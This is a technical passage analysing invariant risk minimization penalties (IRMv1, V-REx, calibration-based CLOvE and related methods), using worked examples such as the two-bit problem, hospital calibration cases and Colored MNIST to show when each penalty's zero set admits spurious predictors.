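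They conclude that any finite list of tests fails to express a meaningful invariance. Each test amounts to $\mathbb{E}_e[h(f)Y] = \mathbb{E}_e[h(f)f]$, and the right-hand side can itself vary with the environment. Their conclusion is correct in general but too strong for some problems. If a predictor outputs only $k$ different values, $k$ tests suffice, for instance those with $h = 1, f, f^2, \ldots, f^{k-1}$. A neural network's outputs usually vary continuously, and in that case no fixed finite list is enough.

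An infinite list of tests can still be manageable. Yang and colleagues' Cramér–von Mises penalty uses one test per threshold, and they prove that these tests can replace a search over every possible weighting. The penalty targets equal squared error at every prediction. It does not enforce calibration, because adding 5 to every output of the causal predictor would leave the penalty at zero. But the same thresholds would work for calibration if $f - Y$ replaced the squared error.

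### When one test is enough

Suppose that the prediction and the label are jointly Gaussian with mean zero in each environment, as they are for any linear predictor in the linear chain. The average label at a given prediction is then a straight line through the origin, $q_e(f) = c_e f$, with $c_e = \mathbb{E}_e[fY]/\mathbb{E}_e[f^2]$. The two quantities become

$$\text{miscalibration} = (1 - c_e)^2\,\mathbb{E}_e[f^2], \qquad \text{IRMv1 derivative} = (1 - c_e)\,\mathbb{E}_e[f^2].$$

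Both are zero only when $c_e = 1$ or the predictor always outputs zero. IRMv1 and mean calibration therefore have the same zero set for such data, because the gap between prediction and average label is proportional to the prediction, and IRMv1 detects gaps of that form. This explains why IRMv1 worked in the linear chain, where its only zeros were the causal predictor and the constant zero.

When the predictions and labels have nonzero means, the IRMv1 derivative can be zero even if the predictions are unrelated to the label. For example, if the predictions in an environment have mean 1 and variance 1 and are independent of a label with mean 2, then $\mathbb{E}_e[f^2] = 2$ and $\mathbb{E}_e[fY] = 1 \times 2 = 2$, so the derivative is zero. Adding the test $h = 1$, which compares the average prediction with the average label, detects the error. For Gaussian data, the two tests together determine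 the slope and intercept of the line relating the label to the prediction, so they guarantee calibration of the mean.

### A false solution in the two-bit problem

Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1's single test is not enough to ensure invariance in the two-bit problem with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta_e = 0.2$ and $0.25$. The shape $X_1$ agrees with the label 90% of the time in both environments, while the color $X_2$ agrees only 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other, which should make the problem easy.

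They consider *odd* predictors, whose output changes sign when both inputs do. Two numbers describe such a predictor. Let $a$ be the prediction at $(X_1, X_2) = (1, 1)$ and $b$ the prediction at $(1, -1)$. The predictions at the opposite inputs are then $-a$ and $-b$. The average labels at those inputs also have opposite signs, so it is enough to list the cases with $X_1 = 1$:

| | $\beta_e = 0.2$ | $\beta_e = 0.25$ | $\beta_e = 0.9$ (test) |
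|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases where shape and color agree | 74% | 70% | 18% |
| Average label at $(1, 1)$, where the model predicts $a$ | 0.946 | 0.929 | 0 |
| Share of cases where they disagree | 26% | 30% | 82% |
| Average label at $(1, -1)$, where the model predicts $b$ | 0.385 | 0.5 | 0.976 |

The IRMv1 penalty is zero when $\mathbb{E}_e[f^2] = \mathbb{E}_e[fY]$ in both training environments:

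$$0.74a^2 + 0.26b^2 = 0.70a + 0.10b,$$
$$0.70a^2 + 0.30b^2 = 0.65a + 0.15b.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $0.04(a^2 - b^2) = 0.05(a - b)$, so either $a = b$ or $a + b = 1.25$. If $a = b$, the remaining equation is $a^2 = 0.8a$, whose solutions are 0 (the constant predictor) and 0.8 (the invariant rule). If $a + b = 1.25$, the remaining equation is $a^2 - 1.25a + 0.28125 = 0$, whose roots are 0.9557 and 0.2943. The predictor with $a = 0.9557$ and $b = 0.2943$ therefore has a zero penalty even though it depends on color. So does the predictor with the two values exchanged.

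With half-squared loss, the candidates compare as follows:

| Predictor | $a$ | $b$ | Loss at $\beta_e = 0.2$ | Loss at $\beta_e = 0.25$ | Test loss at $\beta_e = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.9375 | 0.4464 | 0.150 | 0.161 | 0.304 |
| False solution | 0.9557 | 0.2943 | 0.151 | 0.167 | 0.382 |
| Invariant rule | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 |

(Kamath and colleagues print a test loss of 0.28 for ERM, but the ERM predictor they list gives 0.304. The ranking is the same either way.)

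The false solution has a lower training loss than the invariant rule, so IRMv1 with a very large $\lambda$ selects it. Its test loss is more than twice that of the invariant rule and higher than that of ERM. Kamath and colleagues trace the exact solution as $\lambda$ grows and find that the reliance on color rises steadily. The weight on $X_2$, which is $(a - b)/2$, increases from 0.25 under ERM to 0.33.

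Adding more environments of the same kind does not make the penalty of the false solution positive. The probability of each combination of inputs and label is a linear function of $\beta_e$, and so is the derivative that IRMv1 squares. A linear function that is zero at two values of $\beta_e$ is zero at all of them, so the false solution has a zero penalty even in the test environment, where its loss is 0.382. Extra environments can only change which zero-penalty solution has the lowest training loss. This is the false solution when the training average of $\beta_e$ is below about 0.29, the invariant rule when it is between about 0.29 and 0.71, and the mirror image of the false solution when it is higher.

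Changing $\lambda$ does not help either. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* points out that the false solution has a lower ordinary loss than the invariant rule and the same penalty. No weighting of the two terms can therefore make the invariant rule the minimum.

Léon Bottou, a co-author of the original IRM paper, found that among odd predictors under squared loss, the false solutions exist only if $\alpha$ is below 0.146 or above 0.854. This means the invariant feature must agree with the label, or with its opposite, more than about 85% of the time. Colored MNIST, the benchmark used to introduce IRMv1, lies outside this range. The version closest to it has $\alpha = 0.25$, where the only odd predictors with zero penalty are the constant and the invariant rule $0.5X_1$. With logistic loss, Kamath and colleagues find the same kind of failure for $\alpha$ below 0.077.

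Huh and Baidya found the same pattern in a regression problem. The label is an angle. The invariant feature matches it 75% of the time, and the spurious feature matches it 100% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. A feature that does not match is random. The IRMv1 penalty is again zero for a non-invariant predictor that has a lower training loss than the invariant one. If the spurious feature becomes completely random at test time, their formulas give a squared error of 0.50 for this false solution, 0.44 for the invariant predictor and 1.20 for ERM. The false solution is still far better than ERM here, so how much a false zero hurts test error depends on the problem.

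Accuracy can hide it completely. All three predictors in the last table give the same yes/no answers, because both $a$ and $b$ are positive and the sign of the prediction follows the shape. They are right 90% of the time in every environment, and only their confidence is wrong. Huh and Baidya saw this with neural networks on a version of Colored MNIST in which shape predicts the label 90% of the time. IRMv1 reached 91% test accuracy with a test loss of 0.47, while their own method reached 90% with a loss of 0.29.

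In practice, a network may not reach the false solution. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on a Colored MNIST version of their counterexample, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1 lost the advantage it had shown on the original problem, but the exact solution would have done worse than ERM.

### Scoring the false solution with the other penalties

Requiring calibration rules out the false solution. Where this solution predicts 0.2943, the label averages 0.385 in one training environment and 0.5 in the other. The prediction matches neither average, and because the averages differ, the predictor is not invariant.

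Splitting its loss into miscalibration and noise shows what the IRMv1 test misses. These figures are not in the paper but follow from the table of average labels, again with half-squared loss:

| Environment | Miscalibration, ERM | Miscalibration, false solution | Remaining noise, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta_e = 0.2$ | 0.0005 | 0.0011 | 0.1497 |
| $\beta_e = 0.25$ | 0.0005 | 0.0066 | 0.1607 |
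| $\beta_e = 0.9$ (test) | 0.1939 | 0.2725 | 0.1098 |

Driving the IRMv1 penalty to zero made the predictor less calibrated than ERM in both training environments. At $\beta_e = 0.25$, the false solution is 0.027 too high on 70% of the cases and 0.206 too low on the other 30%. The penalty is still zero because IRMv1 weights each gap by the size of the output, and the larger gap occurs where the output is smaller. The contributions are $0.70 \times 0.9557 \times 0.027 = 0.018$ and $-0.30 \times 0.2943 \times 0.206 = -0.018$, which cancel.

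A second test, $h(f) = f^3$, breaks the tie. Its contributions at $\beta_e = 0.25$ are 0.0166 and −0.0016, because cubing gives the large output far more weight relative to the small one. Among odd predictors in this problem, only the constant and the invariant rule pass both the $f$ and $f^3$ tests.

Wald and colleagues draw the same contrast geometrically. In a single environment, the odd predictors with a zero IRMv1 penalty form a curve in the plane of $a$ and $b$, while the calibrated ones are isolated points. At $\beta_e = 0.2$, a short enumeration gives six such points:

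- $(0, 0)$, the constant predictor;
- $(0.8, 0.8)$, which uses only the shape;
- $(0.6, -0.6)$, which uses only the color;
- $(0.946, 0.385)$, which uses both inputs fully;
- $(0.946, 0)$ and $(0, 0.385)$, which commit themselves only when the two inputs agree or only when they disagree.

All six points lie on the curve. Changing $\beta_e$ moves all but the first two, so only those two are calibrated in both environments. However, the curves for two environments cross at four places.

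V-REx also penalizes the false solution, since that solution's training risks differ between environments, at 0.151 and 0.167. Their variance is only about 0.00007, so V-REx gives the invariant rule a lower objective than the false solution only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 610.

### Which predictors have equal risks

The full zero set of V-REx among odd predictors follows from the same numbers. Setting the two training risks equal gives

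$$0.74a^2 + 0.26b^2 - 2(0.70a + 0.10b) = 0.70a^2 + 0.30b^2 - 2(0.65a + 0.15b),$$

which simplifies to $0.04(a^2 - b^2) = 0.10(a - b)$. The risks are therefore equal when $a = b$ or when $a + b = 2.5$.

The line $a = b$ contains the predictors that ignore color. Their risk is $\frac{1}{2}(a^2 - 1.6a + 1)$ in every environment, with a minimum of 0.18 at $a = 0.8$. On the line $a + b = 2.5$, at least one prediction must be 1.25 or more, although the labels are only $+1$ and $-1$. The lowest risk there is 0.281, at $a = b = 1.25$, and every other predictor on the line depends on color. For example, the predictor with $a = 1.5$ and $b = 1$ has a risk of 0.3125 in both environments, so its V-REx penalty is zero, but it is neither calibrated nor invariant.

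The invariant rule therefore has the lowest loss in the zero set, so V-REx with a very large $\lambda$ finds it, while IRMv1 does not. Many more predictors have equal risks if we allow ones that are not odd, but none has an average training loss below 0.18.

V-REx succeeds here because of the ordinary loss and the symmetry of the problem. Shape is equally reliable on every example, so the invariant rule has the same risk in every environment. In other problems, the V-REx penalty can be zero for a predictor that uses only spurious features. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* proves that, in a linear setting, a predictor that depends on non-invariant features can have the same risk in every environment and a lower objective than the best invariant predictor at every $\lambda$.

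### Combining and replacing the tests

IRMv1 and V-REx have different false zeros, so one can use both. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* combines them and proves that, for odd predictors in the two-bit problem, both penalties are zero only for the constant rule and the invariant rule. In the example above, when $a \neq b$, a zero IRMv1 penalty requires $a + b = 1.25$ and a zero V-REx penalty requires $a + b = 2.5$, so they can't both be zero.

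Without the restriction to odd predictors, the predictors for which both penalties are zero form a circle that includes the constant and the invariant rule. One point on the circle is the predictor that outputs $0.8X_1$ when $X_2 = 1$ and zero when $X_2 = -1$, so it uses the shape only when the digit has one particular color. In every environment, its risk is 0.34 and its IRMv1 derivative is zero. But where it predicts 0.8, the label averages 0.946 in one training environment and 0.929 in the other, so it is not invariant. The invariant rule has a lower risk, 0.18, so minimizing the ordinary loss favors it over this predictor. The combined penalty therefore succeeds in this problem, but a value of zero does not guarantee invariance.

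Huh and Baidya replace the test instead. Their penalty, MRI-v1, requires $\mathbb{E}_e[fY]$ to be the same in all environments and does not compare it with $\mathbb{E}_e[f^2]$. For odd predictors in the two-bit problem,

$$\mathbb{E}_e[fY] = a(0.9 - \beta_e) + b(\beta_e - 0.1),$$

which is independent of $\beta_e$ exactly when $a = b$. The zero set contains all the color-blind predictors and no others, and the ordinary loss then selects $a = 0.8$. The cost is a stronger assumption: the distributions of the label and of the invariant features must be the same in every environment. If a hospital simply has more sick patients, $\mathbb{E}_e[fY]$ can change for a perfectly good model.

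A third approach tests the error against each input separately. *Multi-environment Invariance Learning with Missing Data* (2026) describes a penalty that Fan and colleagues introduced in 2024 for linear regression. It requires the errors in every environment to be uncorrelated with each variable that the model uses. The false solution is $0.625X_1 + 0.331X_2$. At $\beta_e = 0.25$, the average product of its error with $X_1$ is −0.043, and with $X_2$ it is 0.081. IRMv1 weights these two numbers by the model's coefficients and adds them, which gives zero, whereas testing each number separately shows that both are nonzero. Like ICP, this method requires a list of meaningful variables.

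### Confidence is not probability

Exact calibration in every environment guarantees invariance. Wald and colleagues state as a corollary that CLOvE is zero if and only if the predictor is perfectly calibrated in every environment. The corollary holds for the model's confidences but not for its probabilities, because CLOvE pools predictions of 70% and 30%, which both have a confidence of 70%.

A small example shows the gap. Suppose that a model predicts 70% for half the patients and 30% for the other half in each of two hospitals:

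| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Actually ill among the 70% predictions | 80% | 60% |
| Actually ill among the 30% predictions | 40% | 20% |
| Correct when the model says "ill" | 80% | 60% |
| Correct when the model says "healthy" | 60% | 80% |
| Correct overall, at 70% confidence | 70% | 70% |

Every prediction has a confidence of 70%, and the model is right 70% of the time in both hospitals, so CLOvE is zero. Yet among patients given a 70% chance of being ill, 80% are ill in one hospital and 60% in the other, so the model is neither calibrated nor invariant. The expected calibration error, which Wald and colleagues propose for choosing among trained models, is also zero in both hospitals.

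("Correct" has its ordinary meaning here. The formula for correctness in Wald and colleagues, read literally, would count a confident and accurate "healthy" as an error. This looks like a misprint.)

The other two penalties do not help, because both are zero. V-REx is zero because the cross-entropy is 0.611 in both hospitals. For IRMv1 with logistic loss, the outputs are the log-odds 0.847 and −0.847. In hospital A, the predictions are 10 percentage points too low in both groups, and the groups' contributions to the gradient cancel because the outputs have opposite signs. In hospital B, the predictions are 10 points too high in both groups, and the contributions cancel again.

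The example is even less favorable to the penalties if the model's only input is the yes/no feature that separates the two groups. With equal numbers of patients from each hospital, 70% and 30% are the rates in the pooled data, so the predictor is the ERM solution. Its penalty is zero under all three methods, so no value of $\lambda$ would move training away from it. No invariant predictor exists in this case. Even a constant prediction is not invariant, because 60% of patients are ill in hospital A and 40% in hospital B.

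The simple test $h = 1$ detects the problem because the average prediction, 50% in both hospitals, is 10 points too low in A and 10 points too high in B. One can also repair CLOvE by using the predicted probability and the label in place of the confidence and the correctness. With the kernel of Wald and colleagues, the penalty is then 0.0084 in each hospital. For yes/no labels, this change has little downside and removes the need to treat correctness as fixed when computing gradients.

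The distinction is harmless when positive and negative cases mirror each other, as they do for odd predictors in the two-bit problem. A prediction and its opposite are then equally accurate, so calibrated confidences imply calibrated probabilities. Wald and colleagues' finding that CLOvE leaves only the constant and the invariant rule in that problem therefore still holds. The distinction can cause problems when the overall rate of positive labels differs between environments, as it commonly does between hospitals.

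### What each zero implies

Conversely, a predictor that is both invariant and calibrated always has a zero penalty under IRMv1 and the calibration penalties. Under V-REx, its penalty is zero only if the remaining noise is the same in every environment. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* proves that, under squared loss, this condition holds if the distribution of the representation and the average squared label are the same across environments.

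| Zero in every training environment | What it guarantees | A non-invariant predictor that also scores zero | Is it zero for every calibrated, invariant predictor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | No rescaling of the outputs lowers the risk in any environment | $a = 0.9557$, $b = 0.2943$ in the two-bit problem | Yes |
| V-REx | The risks are equal | $a = 1.5$, $b = 1$ in the two-bit problem | Only if the remaining noise is equal |
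| IRMv1 and V-REx together | Both of the above | $0.8X_1$ when $X_2 = 1$, otherwise 0 | Only if the remaining noise is equal |
| CLOvE, computed on confidences | Confidence matches accuracy in each environment | Predictions of 70% and 30% in the two hospitals | Yes |
| Calibration error, computed on probabilities | The predictor is calibrated and invariant across the training environments | None | Yes |

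## What happens when noise or the mix of inputs differs between environments

In the linear chain, the label noise has variance 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The causal rule therefore has unequal risks, and V-REx penalizes it. To see which predictor V-REx selects instead, take $f = aX_1 + bX_2$ and write $N_Y$ and $N_2$ for the noise in $Y$ and $X_2$. The error is

$$Y - f = (1-a-b)X_1 + (1-b)N_Y - bN_2.$$

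The three terms are independent, so the risk is

$$R_s(f) = s\left[(1-a-b)^2 + (1-b)^2\right] + b^2.$$

This is the same at $s = 10$ and $s = 20$ only if the bracket is zero. The bracket is a sum of two squares, so $b = 1$ and $a = 0$. With a very large $\lambda$, V-REx predicts $Y$ from the spurious variable alone:

| Predictor | $a$ | $b$ | Risk at $s = 10$ | Risk at $s = 20$ | V-REx penalty | IRMv1 penalty |
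|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0625 | 0.9375 | 0.918 | 0.957 | 0.0004 | 0.17 |
| $X_2$ alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Causal rule | 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 0 |

(The IRMv1 column uses half-squared loss, as before.) V-REx thus relies on $X_2$ slightly more than ERM does. A predictor that uses only $X_2$ has equal risk in both environments only because two differences cancel. Its miscalibration falls from 0.048 in the first environment to 0.024 in the second, while the remaining noise rises from 0.952 to 0.976.

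V-REx pushes weight toward $X_2$ from the start of training. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* shows that the V-REx penalty initially increases the weight of any feature that covaries more with the label in environments where the initial loss is higher. In the chain, a model that outputs zero has risks of 20 and 40. Between these two environments, the covariance with the label rises from 20 to 40 for $X_2$ but only from 10 to 20 for $X_1$, so the first push toward $X_2$ is twice as strong as the push toward $X_1$.

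Whether this is a failure depends on what changes after training. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, points out that the causal rule's risk grows without limit as the label noise grows, while the risk of the rule that uses $X_2$ alone stays fixed. At $s = 1{,}000$, the two risks are 1,000 and 1. But in the earlier environment where $X_2$ is fixed at one million, only the rule that uses $X_2$ alone fails.

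The IRMv1 penalty is zero only for the causal rule and the constant zero, and the same is true of the penalty for calibration of the mean. The causal rule fails when both mean and variance must be calibrated, because a model that outputs $X_1$ as the mean and one fixed number as the variance would need that number to be 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. This is consistent with the theorem of Wald and colleagues for linear regression, which lets the mean and covariance of the causal inputs vary between environments but assumes the same label noise in all of them.

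### Which variance changes

In the chain, the spread of $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ change together. To separate the effects, let $v_1$, $v_Y$ and $v_2$ be the variances of $X_1$, $N_Y$ and $N_2$. The risk becomes

$$v_1(1-a-b)^2 + v_Y(1-b)^2 + v_2b^2,$$

and the IRMv1 penalty is zero when, in every environment,

$$v_1(a+b)(a+b-1) + v_Y\,b(b-1) + v_2b^2 = 0.$$

Robey lists the equal-risk solutions case by case. The table below lists the IRMv1 solutions alongside a recomputed version of Robey's. The entries assume enough environments for the changing variances to vary independently of one another.

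| What changes | V-REx, very large $\lambda$ | IRMv1, very large $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ | ERM solution | ERM solution |
| $v_2$ | Causal rule | Causal rule |
| $v_1$ and $v_2$ | Causal rule | Causal rule |
| $v_Y$ | $X_2$ alone | Causal rule if $v_1 < 4v_2$; otherwise it may rely on $X_2$ |
| $v_1$ and $v_Y$ | $X_2$ alone | Causal rule |
| $v_Y$ and $v_2$ | No predictor has equal risks | Causal rule |
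| All three | No predictor has equal risks | Causal rule |

The first row differs from Robey's list, which gives the causal rule when $v_Y$ is smaller than $v_2$, $X_2$ alone when it is larger, and any mixture of the two when they are equal. Equal risks require $a + b = 1$, which leaves a risk of $v_Y(1-b)^2 + v_2b^2$. This is lowest at

$$b = \frac{v_Y}{v_Y + v_2},$$

which lies strictly between the two corners. With $v_Y = v_2 = 1$, for example, the best weights are $a = b = 0.5$ and the risk is 0.5, against 1 for either variable alone.

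These are also the ERM weights. When only the spread of $X_1$ changes, the label depends on the two inputs in the same way in every environment, so the training data contain no evidence that $X_2$ is spurious. All the penalties are zero at the ERM solution, so none of them leads to the causal rule.

The fourth row is the hardest case for every method. Suppose $v_1 = 10$ and $v_2 = 1$ in both environments, and only the label noise changes, from 10 to 20. The predictor $-0.113X_1 + X_2$ then has an IRMv1 penalty of zero. Because $X_2$ contains all of the label's noise, that noise cancels out of the error. The error is independent of the prediction and has a variance of 1.127 in both environments, so the predictor has equal risks and is calibrated in both mean and variance. The causal rule has risks of 10 and 20, so IRMv1 with a very large $\lambda$ selects the predictor that relies on $X_2$.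 V-REx selects $X_2$ alone, with a risk of 1.

With only two environments, the results in the other rows can fail too. V-REx still gives them if the changing variances rise together, but if the variances move in opposite directions, their effects on the risk can cancel. For example, let $v_Y = 1$, let $v_1$ rise from 1 to 2 and let $v_2$ fall from 2 to 1. The predictor $0.5X_1 + 0.25X_2$ then has a risk of 0.75 in both environments, lower than the causal rule's risk of 1.

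IRMv1 solves the original chain because $v_1$ and $v_Y$ change in exact proportion there. If the label noise rose from 10 to 30 instead of 20, the predictor $-0.56X_1 + 1.11X_2$ would also have a zero penalty. Its risks would be 3.3 and 5.6, compared with 10 and 30 for the causal rule, so its IRMv1 objective would be lower.

### Simulations with more variables

Krueger and colleagues ran V-REx on the enlarged chain that Arjovsky and colleagues had used to test IRMv1. They measured the mean squared error of the estimated weights over seven trials. For the variants with no hidden variable and unscrambled inputs, the results were:

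| Noise that differs between environments | Weights on $X_1$, IRM | Weights on $X_1$, V-REx | Weights on $X_2$, IRM | Weights on $X_2$, V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in $X_2$ | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Noise in $Y$ | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.103 | 19.2 |

(Krueger and colleagues call the first variant homoskedastic and the second heteroskedastic. The text of Arjovsky and colleagues attaches the two labels the other way round.)

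The two methods perform about equally well when the noise in $X_2$ differs. When the label noise differs, V-REx puts large weights on $X_2$. Krueger and colleagues derive why this happens when $X_1$ and $X_2$ are single variables. If $Y$ affects $X_2$ with strength $w$ and only the label noise differs, equal risks require a weight of $1/w$ on $X_2$ and none on $X_1$. A weak effect therefore leads to a very large weight, which may explain the size of the error.

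They also tried to correct for unequal noise by subtracting the label's variance from each environment's risk. This did not solve the problem, and it raised errors to around 1 in variants where plain V-REx had worked. The linear chain suggests why. The label's total variance there is $2s$, so the causal rule's adjusted risk is $s - 2s = -s$, which still differs between the environments. A model that always outputs zero has an adjusted risk of zero in both. Subtracting only the noise variance would be correct, but measuring it requires already knowing the causal rule.

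Krueger and colleagues do not consider REx's assumption about the label overly restrictive. That seems optimistic for measurements such as length of hospital stay, which can easily vary more in one hospital than in another. They suggest that a variant of REx might work under IRM's weaker assumption, but leave it to future work.

### When only the mix of inputs changes

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes between environments, but the label depends on them in the same way. For example, one hospital may have more smokers than another, while smoking carries the same risk of cancer in both. The best prediction for each input is then the same in every environment, so a representation that keeps the whole input satisfies the IRM constraint. If the model is flexible enough to learn that prediction, ERM learns it and IRM brings no improvement.

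Krueger and colleagues go further and say that any predictor is invariant in this situation. This is true of invariance given the full input, but not of invariance given the model's output. For example, a model that gives the same prediction to neat and messy digits will be right more often where neat digits are common. IRM can therefore penalize a model that is too simple, but nothing in the penalty steers that model toward rare inputs.

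Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that ERM is especially useful when some available predictor has zero error in every environment. They expect many image-labeling tasks to come close to this, because people assign the labels by looking at the images, and using several annotators makes the labels nearly deterministic. Invariance is more useful when the label comes from another source, such as when a model must predict a biopsy result from an X-ray. Even then, they see no reason to expect good predictions on inputs outside the range of all the training environments, unless the relationship has a simple form that can be extended beyond that range.

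V-REx can still help under covariate shift if the model has limited capacity. In an example from Krueger and colleagues, a model has to identify cases as cheap or costly. In the extreme version, it cannot see any features and can only choose the probability $p$ of answering "cheap". If a fraction $q$ of cases are costly, a false alarm costs $u$ and a missed costly case costs $v$, its risk is

$$R_q(p) = (1-p)(1-q)u + pqv.$$

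Suppose that $u = 1$ and $v = 4$, and that 5% of cases are costly in one environment and 15% in the other. ERM always answers "cheap", with risks of 0.2 and 0.6. So does group DRO, because "cheap" is the better answer in both environments. The risks are equal only at

$$p = \frac{u}{u+v} = 0.2,$$

where the risk is 0.8 for every possible mix. V-REx with a very large $\lambda$ selects this value, which also minimizes the worst risk over all mixes. If half of the cases later turn out to be costly, the ERM model's risk rises to 2 and the V-REx model's stays at 0.8. The price is a higher risk in both training environments, which pays off only if the mix changes considerably.

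### Colored MNIST with unbalanced environments

Spurious features and covariate shift often occur together. Krueger and colleagues built three versions of Colored MNIST that combine them. In each, the color's relationship with the label still differs between the training environments, and so does the frequency of something else:

- **Class imbalance:** the share of digits from 0 to 4. This also changes how often each label occurs, so it is not purely a covariate shift.
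- **Digit imbalance:** the share of the digits 1, 2, 6 and 7, with 0 and 5 removed from the data.
- **Color imbalance:** the share of one of two versions of red and one of two versions of green.

A parameter $p$ sets the imbalance. At $p = 0$ the two training environments do not overlap in the relevant property, and the imbalance shrinks as $p$ rises to 0.5. V-REx performed significantly better than IRM in all three versions with the settings Arjovsky and colleagues chose for IRM, although the two had been close on the standard problem. Each result averages only three runs.

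To check whether poor hyperparameters explained IRM's weak performance, Krueger and colleagues tried 340 random combinations for each value of $p$, varying the network's size, the learning rate, the penalty strength, the number of steps before the penalty took effect and the length of training. They counted how many combinations exceeded 50% test accuracy. At strong imbalances, none did with IRM. With V-REx, 4.4% did under class imbalance and 23.7% under digit imbalance, both at $p = 0.1$, and 2.0% did under color imbalance at $p = 0.2$.

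These rates favor V-REx, but they do not show that it is reliable. The lowest rate corresponds to about seven successful combinations out of 340, and a practitioner without test labels would not know which seven. At high values of $p$, V-REx had a lower success rate because more of its runs ended with higher accuracy on the test data than on the training data. Krueger and colleagues exclude such runs from their more detailed count because this pattern usually means the model has learned a degenerate rule such as "the opposite of the color".

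The tests also meet an assumption that V-REx needs. Colored MNIST flips 25% of the labels whatever the digit, so a model that recognizes shapes has the same risk for any mix of digits. Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, removed this advantage by making the flip probability depend on the digit. They first compared the V-REx penalties of an ideal rule that uses only the digit and one that uses only the color:

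| Mix of digits | V-REx penalty, digit rule | V-REx penalty, color rule |
|---|---|---|
| Same in both environments | 0 | 0.0054 |
| Different | 0.0011 | 0.0004 |

When the mix of inputs differs between environments, V-REx penalizes the correct rule more than the spurious one because one environment has more of the hard cases, as in the earlier example of neat and messy digits.

Wong and colleagues address this by reweighting. When comparing two environments, they weight each example's loss in one environment by how common its stable features are in the other. In the earlier example, a correct model errs on 5% of neat digits and 30% of messy ones, and neat digits make up 80% of one environment and 40% of the other. The weighted risks are

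$$0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.30 = 0.052$$

in the first environment and

$$0.4 \times 0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.6 \times 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.052$$

in the second. The unweighted risks were 0.10 and 0.20. A color rule that errs on 10% of all digits in the first environment and 20% in the second has weighted risks of 0.044 and 0.088, so a penalty on the squared difference still detects it.

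On images, the test accuracies were as follows:

| Method | Same mix of digits | Different mix |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.8% | 51.1% |
| IRM | 67.2% | 61.3% |
| V-REx | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Weighted risks | 75.1% | 74.7% |

IRM also loses accuracy when the mix of inputs changes, even though its penalty is still zero for the correct rule. Wong and colleagues attribute such losses to limited data, because IRMv1 averages a gradient over the whole environment, which makes a violation confined to a small group of inputs hard to detect. The settings for all the methods in the table were chosen using data from the test environment, so the accuracies are optimistic.

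The weighting requires knowing how common the stable features are, but finding those features is the original problem. Wong and colleagues therefore alternate between training the predictor and estimating the frequencies, with no guarantee that this converges. Their method also assumes that the label's distribution given the stable features is the same in every environment, so it does not help in the linear chain, where that distribution changes.

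### Control tasks with distracting inputs

In reinforcement learning, an agent's behavior affects which situations it encounters, so changes in inputs and noise occur together. Krueger and colleagues tested the penalties on two simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: making a two-legged figure walk and a finger spin an object.

The agent received its normal observations with added noise, plus noise-free copies of one or two state variables multiplied by a scale factor. The factor was 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 3 in the test environment. The copies were more informative than the noisy observations, but their relationship with the reward changed with the scale factor. The agent learned a control policy and also learned to predict its next three rewards from the observation and its next three actions.

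Krueger and colleagues used a third task, balancing a pole on a cart, to tune the penalty strength and when to increase it, which avoided fitting these settings to the two tasks they reported. V-REx outperformed both IRM and ERM on each reported task, averaged over ten runs. They conclude that its robustness to covariate shift outweighed its difficulty with unequal noise. The experiment supports the ranking of the methods more than this explanation, because it did not vary covariate shift and noise separately.

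### The assumption behind each penalty

Eastwood and colleagues express the difference as one between invariant risks, which require the label to be equally predictable in every environment, and invariant functions, which require only the expected label given its causes to stay the same. The following table applies this test to numerical labels, asking whether the best predictor based on the stable features still has a zero penalty:

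| Penalty | Mix of inputs changes, all equally noisy | Mix changes, some inputs noisier than others | Label noise changes between environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Calibration of the mean | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Calibration of mean and variance | Yes | Yes, if the predicted variance can depend on the input | No |
| V-REx | Yes | Generally no | No |
| Weighted risks | Yes | Yes | No |

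With yes/no labels, IRMv1 and mean calibration largely lose their tolerance for label noise, because a change in noise usually changes the expected label too. Suppose the shape in the two-bit problem agreed with the label 75% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. The best shape-only predictor would be $0.5X_1$ in the first and $0.8X_1$ in the second. No nonzero multiple of the shape would have a zero IRMv1 penalty, equal risks or correct probabilities in both environments. If one hospital's diagnoses are less reliable than the others', a medically sound predictor can therefore look spurious under all three kinds of penalty.

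## How many training environments each penalty needs

A set of training environments can fall short in two ways. It may not rule out predictors that use spurious features, or a relationship that is stable across the set may change in other environments. The false solution of the two-bit problem shows only the first failure, because its IRMv1 penalty is zero in every environment of the problem's family.

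### A stable combination of unstable features

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* studies the first failure in a simple model. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and each feature is Gaussian with a mean proportional to $Y$. The constant is the same in every environment for invariant features but depends on the environment for spurious ones.

Suppose two spurious features have unit variance, with means $2Y$ and $0$ in one training environment and $0$ and $2Y$ in the other. Each feature is informative in only one environment, but their sum has mean $2Y$ and variance 2 in both. A predictor based on the sum is right 92% of the time in either environment, and the log-odds of a positive label are always twice the sum. The predictions and labels have the same joint distribution in both environments, so the predictor can be calibrated with equal risks, and all three penalties are zero. A predictor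 based on an invariant feature with mean $Y$ and unit variance would be right only 84% of the time. If the spurious features have means $-2Y$ and $0$ in a later environment, the predictor based on their sum is right 8% of the time.

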